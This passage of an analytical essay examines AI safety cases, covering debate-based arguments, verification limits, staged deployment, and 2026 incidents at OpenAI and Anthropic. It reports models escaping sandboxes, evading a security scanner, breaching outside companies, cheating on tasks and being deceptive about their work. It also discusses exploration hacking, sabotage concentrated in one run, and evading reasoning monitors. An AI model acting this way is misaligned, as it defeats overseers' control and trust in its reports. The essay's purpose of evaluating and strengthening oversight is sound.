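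This assumption is easier to examine if the developer states the margin and the rate of progress. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at eight times the level measured in tests, and it doubles every four months. Three doublings would close the gap, so the result would hold for a year. If poor elicitation made the model look half as capable as it was, two doublings would close the gap, and the result would hold for eight months. If progress also accelerated to a doubling every two months, the result would hold for only four months. A developer who tests every six months would retest in time under the first two sets of assumptions but not under the last.

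The calculation also assumes smooth progress, but a new tool or a permanent memory could produce most of a year's gain in a day. Barrett and colleagues examined three challenges about timing in their trial case. One was that capabilities could grow during the period the claim covers. Another was that code written by the AI was already in shipped products, so a later test might reveal a problem too late to prevent it.

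Developers could test the assumption by publishing a forecast of each successor's scores before they run the tests. A score above the forecast range would count against the method of extrapolation, even if the new model was harmless. Even after 20 successors in a row had stayed within the forecast range, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one would exceed it would still be about 14%. That figure is optimistic because it treats the 20 models as independent draws from an unchanging process, whereas one new training technique could make all the earlier forecasts a poor guide.

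### A safety case based on debate

Another approach is to try to replace repeated behavioural tests with an argument about what training rewards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. People can't reliably check its work themselves, so they can't simply test whether its answers are correct.

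In the sketch, developers place the agent in an offline datacentre and send it questions. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They have trained the agent through debates between two AI systems. One, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Simulated human judges judge the final claims in this breakdown, and the outcome determines the reward. Debates continue during deployment so that training can correct the agent if it drifts.

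The safety case makes four main claims. The first is that training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play. The second is that the agent's answers are then wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. The third is that continued training keeps the error rate below a limit during deployment, and the fourth is that the agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors. Each claim depends on assumptions that nobody has yet fully established.

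To play as well as possible, the debaters have to try every strategy that would earn a high reward. A model could avoid learning a strategy by never trying it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might keep a counterargument hidden from people by never using it. The sketch therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model is not passing up substantial rewards. One proposal is to keep the prover fixed and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking. But its reward would also stay high if the estimator held back useful objections during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to obtain such a guarantee, and call this a major gap.

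The debate must also reward true answers over false ones that are hard to refute. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that it contains a flaw, but finding the flaw would take more computation than either has. Under older rules, a dishonest debater could use such an argument to force a draw. The estimator assigns probabilities that are supposed to make this a losing strategy. The sketch requires a mathematical proof that they do, and it relies on a version of the method that was unpublished when the sketch appeared.

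That method also assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues leave the place for evidence of this blank in their diagram. Stability is the least worrying of the assumptions because, as they point out, an unstable question would get no answer, so a failure of stability would make the agent less useful but not necessarily less safe.

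Human judgement matters much more. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but the agent would learn to exploit biases that the judges share. Researchers could measure these biases in mathematics, where they can check the answers, though a judge who is reliable in mathematics may not be reliable about research plans. The model that simulates the judges might also imitate them inaccurately. Even perfect judges can miss an error if each sees only one small claim. A debater could change a word's meaning from one claim to the next, and every claim could look correct on its own. The method in the sketch does not prevent this, although some other forms of debate do.

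The last assumption is that the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. If ρ is the most damage that one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T is the total number of decisions, then the loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. Divided by T, the first term shrinks as the deployment goes on, because training corrects the mistakes it can detect. The second leaves an average loss of about ρε′ per decision, however long the deployment lasts. If a single decision can cause a catastrophe, ρ is enormous and the bound gives no comfort.

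An agent with a low average error rate may also be dangerous if its errors are concentrated in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, at most 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in the same run. If errors occurred independently, the chance of 30 in one run would be about one in five million. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in 999 runs and take 30 bad actions in the thousandth. Its average error rate would be 0.003%, far below the 1% limit. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, and the runs must not be able to coordinate. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that runs must be isolated, and note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

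Experiments so far support only part of the approach. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The sketch is still useful because it replaces the vague question of whether an agent is honest with narrower questions, some of which researchers can answer by proof or experiment. For instance, evidence that judges share a strong bias about AI research would count against the safety case before anyone deployed the agent.

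### Does mathematics rule out verifying AI safety?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a truly general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". An infallible algorithm never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time.

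Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. A perfect safety checker could be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. We could build a system that silently runs the program and then does something harmful if it finishes. That system is safe only if the program runs forever, so checking the system's safety would show whether the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

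Real computers are finite, so a checker could in principle go through every state of one particular system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this but points out that the search may be too long to finish, as it would be for the roughly 10^44 positions in chess. A related theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary safety property holds in all finite systems.

These results are sound, but a safety case only needs a good argument about one system, or a narrow class of systems, not a universal checker. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs finish, even though no method works for every program. A regulator can also accept an incomplete checker, which sometimes returns "don't know", and treat that result as a refusal. Some safe systems will then stay off the market, but Rice's theorem does not prevent the approved ones from being safe. Such a checker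 might approve no useful model at all. Whether it would is an engineering question that the theorem does not settle.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers AI systems that rewrite themselves. The paper proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether its safety status will stay the same after the next change. It therefore concludes that a system's safety can be certified to persist only after the system has stopped changing its behaviour.

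That conclusion does not follow, as the paper's own example shows. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the modified version answers only the input 0. If we know that the current version is safe, we can therefore predict with certainty that the next one will not be. The difficulty in the theorem comes from not knowing whether the current version is safe. A system's safety can also be certifiable even if the system never stops changing. For example, a program that alternates forever between answering 0 to every input and answering 1 to every input is always safe, because it always gives an answer.

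Under some rules of self-modification, predicting whether the next version will be safe is impossible in general. For example, if the next version could wait for an arbitrary program to finish before answering anything, predicting its safety would require solving Turing's halting problem. The sensible response is to forbid such modifications. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem need not apply if a system can change itself only in a small, fixed set of ways, though this reduces its capacity to improve. The paper's argument against having one AI supervise another relies on the same theorem and is also about certainty. Buhl and colleagues claim only a limit on the error rate, so the theorem does not refute their approach.

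The result closest to ordinary testing concerns any checker that approves a system if it handles a finite set of inputs correctly. For every such checker, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all others. The construction works only if the inputs are fixed in advance. If testers draw 300 inputs at random from real use, they have at least a 95% chance of catching a system that fails on 1% or more of such inputs. Passing all 300 supports a bound on the failure rate, though it does not prove that the system never fails. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this limit to the result, writing that probabilistic methods are blocked "at the level of exact guarantees".

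A model that recognises tests resembles the constructed system, since it could behave well on whatever the testers choose. Random sampling then helps only if the model cannot distinguish the sample from real use. This is a serious problem, but evaluators have to investigate it model by model, because they cannot derive its size from a theorem about all possible programs.

### High assurance and staged deployment

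Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that if very powerful systems arrive within a few years, developers will probably not be able to show that the risk from them is very low. He also doubted that companies would voluntarily stop if they could not show this. The evidence so far supports the technical part of his view. Tests cannot establish failure rates as low as would be needed, the theories that might replace testing do not exist, and the most detailed safety argument based on training has gaps that its proponents do not know how to fill.

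One reply is that developers do not have to justify full deployment at the start. Barrett and colleagues recommend structuring decisions to increase understanding, through iterative development or gradual deployment. Once a system exists and a few people are using it under close supervision, a regime 3 claim becomes a regime 2 claim, and some untested conditions are tested.

By the rule of three, if a developer sees no serious failure in the first 1,000 sessions, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30 failures in the next 10,000 sessions. If there are none, the bound falls to about 0.03%, but a further tenfold expansion to 100,000 sessions could again bring about 30. The developer therefore has to be able to tolerate roughly 30 failures at each tenfold step, unless it has other evidence that the rate is lower. On Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, the chance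 of getting through such a step with no failure is only about 9%.

Like monitoring, staged deployment therefore suits only failures that people can notice and reverse. For catastrophes, the developer has to look for precursors. It could count attempts to escape from a sandbox and stop the expansion if they exceed a limit set in advance. To rely on this, the developer needs grounds to expect that a catastrophe would have such precursors. A model that waits for a real opportunity might produce none while its access is limited. If so, their absence in the early stages would be no evidence about what the model would do with more access.

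Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. By that standard, a small release that the developer can withdraw can be justified by a weaker safety case than publishing a model's weights (the numbers that define it), because nobody can recall the copies. A small release can also produce evidence for the next decision, but if the developer replaces the model partway through, the count of failure-free sessions restarts from zero unless the developer can justify carrying over the old results.

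## What happens to safety claims when events contradict them?

When an event contradicts a safety claim, the developer can give up the claim, blame an auxiliary assumption or narrow the claim's scope. Lakatos's test for the last two responses is whether they lead to new predictions that people can check. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this choice in 2026, OpenAI more than once.

### OpenAI's long-running model

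In 2026 OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that during this use staff had seen unwanted behaviour that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model was told to post benchmark results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's own rules, which called for a public submission. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way past the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

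The post quotes no earlier safety claim about the model, so there is no specific statement for these events to refute. But when OpenAI gave staff access, it relied on test results to infer that the model would behave safely in limited, monitored use. It has since given up one auxiliary assumption behind that inference, that tests designed for shorter tasks would show how a model behaves over hours or days. OpenAI now writes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

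Short tests can miss this kind of problem because they give the model few attempts. Suppose each attempt to get round a restriction has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others. A model that makes ten attempts before the test ends will succeed at least once about 5% of the time, while one that makes 500 attempts over several days will do so about 92% of the time.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity.

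This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The incident was minor judged by the damage done, but more serious judged by what the model attempted. A rule set before the replay could have specified which of these to use for the rating.

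OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. A single serious case would refute this, but the post doesn't define "serious" or include the number of sessions. Even after 300 independent sessions with no detected cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper bound from the rule of three), or 2% if the monitor caught only half of such cases.

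The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the disclosure but objected to the remedy. In the blogger's view, the underlying problem is that the model will break restrictions to finish a task, and a company that keeps patching individual symptoms is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's post gives a partial diagnosis. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training this skill kept them aligned for longer. If forgetting causes the violations, they should become more common as a session goes on, and reminders should prevent them. But forgetting can't explain the scanner case, because the model wrote that it was deliberately getting round the scanner.

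OpenAI could test whether it has fixed the underlying problem by setting some of the incidents aside and building no training data or evaluations from them. A general improvement should reduce violations in those situations too. OpenAI says that improving on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, which is the right kind of prediction, but it gives no figures.

### Agents that attacked real organisations

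In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a test task. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had escaped their tests and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

We can tell which of the two companies' safety claims these events refuted by comparing the events with earlier statements in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and July post, and in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6.

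| Earlier statement | Effect of the disclosures |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026: the process for managing systemic risks covers models deployed externally and "in some cases internally". | None, because the agents were under test |
| OpenAI, July 2026: there has been no serious circumvention since staff regained access to the long-running model. | None, because the statement is about staff use of one model |
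| Anthropic, early 2026: security monitoring has detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. | None on what Anthropic had detected by then, but repeating it would require an argument about the models' goals |
| Anthropic, early 2026: the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low. | Little, because the breaches were not catastrophes |

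The events did not contradict any of the four statements, mainly because none of them was about the assumption that failed, which was that the test environments would contain the agents. Any evaluation of a dangerous skill depends on that assumption, but a safety case that covers only deployment can leave it out.

The breaches are weaker evidence about propensity, or what a model tends to do. A model in a hacking exercise might attack a real company because it ignores limits that get in its way, or because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise. Containment has failed in both cases, but only the first explanation is evidence against a claim that the model respects limits. Investigators can try to tell which explanation is right by reading the model's reasoning, provided that the reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour.

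By November, OpenAI had explicitly given up the assumption that sandboxing alone could contain highly capable models, writing that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on it. It also widened its safety process to include a review at each stage from research to external release. Narrowing the scope would have been easier, since the company could have pointed out that its framework was never about models under test.

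The revision made checkable predictions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the expanded monitoring should produce an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff should then pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

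OpenAI first tested the system on a recording of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what had happened in the incident when they built the system.

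A better test came in September, when a configuration error let an OpenAI model in training reach the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was a real test because OpenAI had not planned it. The monitoring passed, but the network isolation failed only weeks after OpenAI had tightened it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, then resumed with the models cut off from the internet.

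One success is weak evidence of how often the monitor works. Even if the September case were a random sample of escapes, it would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches more than 5% of them. It probably isn't a random sample, because OpenAI is more likely to learn of an escape if the monitor catches it. The number of disclosures is also a poor guide to how often incidents happen. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues at the time, so more disclosures may reflect better reporting.

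The new arrangement also relies partly on reading a model's reasoning to monitor it, which may not keep working. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. A detection rate measured on one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next.

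Some of the new claims are about ordinary software and are much easier to test. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that blocks all requests to the models used in frontier research if it breaks down. Whatever the model is like, engineers can stop jobs and time the delay, then switch the system off and check whether requests are blocked.

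### The Opus 4.6 report and METR's review

Anthropic wrote its report on Opus 4.6 in early 2026, before the disclosures, and concluded that the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR then examined an unredacted version and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but disputes some of the reasons for it.

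| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Models trained in the current way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. | Agrees |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. | Uncertain, with significant problems in the reasoning |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards. | Agrees, but with significant problems in the reasoning |

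The disagreement about hiding goals concerns only one of the four verdicts, but it matters more than that suggests, because if the model could hide its goals, the assessment's failure to find any is weak evidence that it had none. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, though none of it was very serious.

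One form of misbehaviour was cheating on tasks. When METR measured how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, it found 19 cheating runs, compared with five for the earlier Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and cheating-detection methods for the two models. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

Anthropic thought the misbehaviour it knew about came from the model being too eager to complete its assigned tasks, and not from any more specific dangerous goal. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that the model will break rules when that helps it finish a task but not when it gets in the way. Cheating fits the explanation, but quietly damaging its own assigned work would not. However, Anthropic did not say how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its claim that the model had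 no dangerous goals. METR listed this omission as a minor problem, but it seems more important, because without a limit Anthropic could keep this explanation despite almost any number of bad results.

METR relied on the model's deployment history as well as the report, saying it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The lack of major incidents is good evidence against frequent, visible sabotage, but weaker evidence against the slow kinds in the report, such as a model doing safety research slightly worse than it could.

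Anthropic revised the report between February and March in response to METR's review, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In one of the significant objections, METR had said that Anthropic should make falsifiable claims about the abilities sabotage would require. In its final review, METR still criticizes a "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about which long tasks the model could complete.

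Later that month, METR (2026) described a more practical test, in which METR staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Anthropic had admitted in the report that it had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end, so the exercise could have exposed serious flaws. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed, but none severely undermined the report's major claims.

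### What would change Anthropic's conclusion?

Anthropic listed circumstances that would call parts of its argument into doubt, at least until it had investigated further. Some are quite precise:

| Part of the argument | What would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| The safeguards would work against a new model. | A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, the test of completing a side task unnoticed |
| The tests of deceptive ability are sensitive enough. | A new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 on any of the sabotage tests |
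| Progress is gradual. | A new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one, or an equivalent gain from earlier training |
| Many people can see what the model does. | Use in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility |
| The audit can find dangerous goals. | An unexpected and "egregiously misaligned" action by an audited model that could substantially raise one of the risks |

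These conditions limit the claim better than the four-month period in DeepMind's case, since a sudden improvement in the model would trigger several of them. The limits may still be too loose. Opus 4.6 succeeded on SHADE-Arena in 18% of attempts when a monitor could see its reasoning. If sabotage required three independent successes in a row, a model with Opus 4.6's success rate would manage it about 0.6% of the time. A model with a 59% success rate, still below the 60% limit, would manage it about 21% of the time.

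A limit of this kind also depends on the accuracy of the original score. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. Anthropic's later update on Mythos Preview put earlier models' success rates at roughly zero. Halving Opus 4.6's failure rate means reaching a success rate of 59% if the reported score is right, but only about 50% if the true score was near zero. Anthropic could avoid this confusion by stating the limit as a fixed score on a fixed version of the test.

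The July disclosures show a different problem with the last condition in the table, which is worded too loosely for an outsider to tell whether it has been met. If the Claude models involved had been through an alignment audit, their breaches of three companies might seem to meet it. Anthropic could reply that attacking systems in a hacking exercise is not "egregiously misaligned", or that the breaches did not raise any of the risks in the report, such as sabotage of safety research, and either reply might be right.

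METR wanted to add one more condition to the list. An earlier report, from summer 2025, had relied on the assumption that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, where safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's. The new report left out this assumption, although one of its eight risks was sabotage inside other AI developers. If another major developer began using a Claude model at scale, part of the argument would weaken without triggering any of the listed conditions.

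### Inability claims that expire

Clymer and colleagues had expected inability arguments to fail as models improved. By early 2026 this was happening to Anthropic's claim that its models could not do the work of an AI researcher.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which its sabotage report quotes, says that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of this ability, so those tests could no longer provide evidence that the model lacked it. On one task, making a piece of low-level code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new scaffold, exceeding the 300-fold threshold that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic still did not think the model had reached the level that would require stronger safeguards, but called the case for that conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model".

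That case now rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found that this overstated the result, because five of the 16 had first given more worrying answers. Three had said such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up may also have pressured them.

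Even without that problem, 16 answers would be weak evidence. If they came from a random sample, as many as 17% of employees might still disagree with them, at 95% confidence. A survey also measures employees' beliefs, which are only indirect evidence of what a model can do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviews a separate Anthropic risk report, adds that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could replace a researcher. The risk report's claims covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they did not apply to Mythos Preview.

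In effect, Anthropic eventually replaced its claim that the model could not do a researcher's job with the claim that the model would be safe enough even if it could. It had committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do. The new claim was a real concession, and it came with the list of conditions that outsiders can now use to challenge it.

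The new argument still contains inability claims, but they are about deception. The model should be unable to hide its goals or to work out a complex plan without writing it down. Anthropic measured hidden reasoning by giving the model mathematics problems without letting it write out its working. Opus 4.6 could solve about half of the problems that take a person roughly 2.4 minutes. When the prompt repeated each problem five times, it could solve about half of those that take a person roughly 3.3 minutes. Opus 4.5 did about equally well.

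The margin looks wide on those figures, since planning a sabotage campaign takes much longer than three minutes. But METR wanted measurements with much stronger elicitation. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently even with its written reasoning switched off. If so, the time limit on mathematics problems is a poor guide to what a model can conceal. These claims will also no longer hold if models get better at reasoning without writing it down, and developers will need to notice when that happens.

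In August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework, and applied its strictest controls without waiting for proof. If developers bear the burden of proof, they should do the same whenever they can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They should replace the inability claim with a control argument, which holds that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability.

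The overall conclusions have changed much less than the reasons for them. In 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible", and it said almost the same about Opus 4.6.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, eight days after the model in training reached the internet, OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's own conduct in August shows why such a rule is needed. It kept its largest planned run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment", but it is unclear from that phrase which results would justify starting the run.

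Under the guidelines, developers should provide evidence about alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, they should check that training does not reward cheating, track whether the model recognises tests, and prevent automated graders from seeing its step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to make that reasoning look good. For containment, they should repeatedly attack the sandboxes using models from the training run itself. For monitoring, they should have a live system that catches a high proportion of misaligned actions, and store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

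Three things could then stop a run:

1. **A test result.** The Indian Express reports that developers should set "specific blocking thresholds" for how often a model recognises that it is being tested.
2. **An unanswered alarm.** A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
3. **A veto.** Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to block the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

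The threshold for recognising tests is the only part of the guideline that ties the decision to a result that could count against the model's safety. The guideline lets the developer set the figure, so outsiders can't know whether a run passed unless the developer publishes it in advance. If developers count only what models write in their reasoning, they will also miss cases where a model suspects a test without writing that down, as Mythos Preview did.

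The automatic pause depends on whether someone responds to the alert, so a tired engineer could acknowledge the alert and let the run continue. The rule OpenAI described in August for critical boundaries was stricter, because staff had to show that the alert was false. Managers with a veto can respond to evidence that nobody anticipated, but they can also accept any result. OpenAI suggests making senior managers accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, which might help if the reviews also reward them for stopping a run.

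Test results can stop a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on two measures of alignment. It was more deceptive about what it had done, and it more often went beyond its task without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems on both findings. A rule that each model must be at least as well aligned as the last would also have stopped this release, and a developer could easily state it in advance. But the same rule would allow the release of a dangerous model if the previous one had been equally dangerous.

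By November OpenAI had arranged for outsiders to assess some more specific claims, to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not bring out subversion.
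- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

A confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third claim, and an attempt with no visible sign in the model's reasoning would count against the fourth. Apollo plans to publish two reports after four months of work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. These claims would be a good basis for deciding whether to continue a run, provided OpenAI says beforehand what it will do if Apollo rejects one.

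OpenAI's leaders went further in a proposal covered by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) in December. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore acquire a dangerous skill by reasoning for longer without crossing the next level, unless the other evaluations OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity detected it.

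## How does a claim change its meaning between test and conclusion?

When a developer narrows a safety claim after an incident, readers can compare the old wording with the new. A claim can also change meaning while its wording stays the same, which is harder to notice. Logicians call this equivocation. An argument equivocates if it uses a word in two senses and persuades only readers who overlook the difference, as in "feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark".

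Equivocation is less obvious in safety arguments. The developer of the invented model that failed all 40 intrusion exercises might argue that customers need no monitoring because the model "cannot hack". The exercises support this claim only if it means that the model failed them, but for the conclusion to follow, it must mean that nobody could break into a network with the model's help.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a related pattern in 2005 and named it after the motte-and-bailey castle, which has a pleasant but exposed yard (the bailey) next to a fortified mound (the motte). People make a bold claim in everyday use, retreat to a modest one when challenged, and return to the bold one afterwards. Our developer might advertise a model that "cannot hack", tell a critic that it had only reported the results of 40 exercises, and leave the advertisement up. This can happen without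 dishonesty, since the engineers may defend the modest claim while the sales staff use the bold one. But it makes the bold claim hard to refute, because if a customer used the model to break into a system, the developer could reply that it had only made the modest claim.

Six things can change between a test and a conclusion:

| What changes | What the exercises support | What the developer goes on to claim |
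|---|---|---|
| Object | The model failed with the testers' tools. | The product is safe with any customer's tools. |
| Property | The model did not solve the exercises. | The model lacks the skill. |
| Strength | Testers found no evidence of intrusion skills. | The model has no intrusion skills. |
| Conditions | The model failed within a one-hour limit. | The model fails however long it has. |
| Scoring rule | The model solved none by permitted methods. | The model solved none. |
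| Threshold | The model is below this year's danger level. | The model is below the danger level, whatever that was last year. |

DeepMind's scheming case, whose conclusion varied in scope across the paper, also shows how the object of a claim can change. Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse the case for their fictional robotics company and found that it depended on assumptions about Google's internal oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get. They suggest that what DeepMind called an inability case was therefore really a control case. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, critics accused Meta in 2025 of a cruder substitution, in which it published results for Llama 4 from an internal build instead of the version it released.

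OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which failing a task could be mistaken for lacking an ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The test used the benchmark's official harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. This harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score rose to 38.3%. The company had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, because a player who forgets their plan after every move will struggle to learn a game. The low score was accurate, but it did not show that the model was bad at learning games. If the games had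 tested a dangerous skill, the same mistake would have made the model look safer than it was.

Shortening a claim often changes its strength. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which Astra could run its own code in a sandbox. A footnote reads: "No evidence of trying to break out of the sandbox was observed." A reader could retell this as "Astra did not try to break out", but the footnote supports that only if an attempt would very likely have been noticed. ARC Prize was studying how Astra solves puzzles and describes no search for escape attempts, so the footnote is only weak evidence that there were none.

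A score of zero has a similar problem. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorised scope. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result does not show that Astra never exceeds its scope, and the two models may have been tested under different conditions. OpenAI specifies that the 48% was "without production safeguards" but does not say in the same sentence whether Astra's 0% was too. If Astra had safeguards and Sol did not, we could not tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the model.

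### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra on a private set of games, using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model.

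| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake in its launch coverage. Astra's apparent lead of 92 percentage points shrinks to 55 when both models use the standard harness. The other 37 points come from changing Astra's harness and settings.

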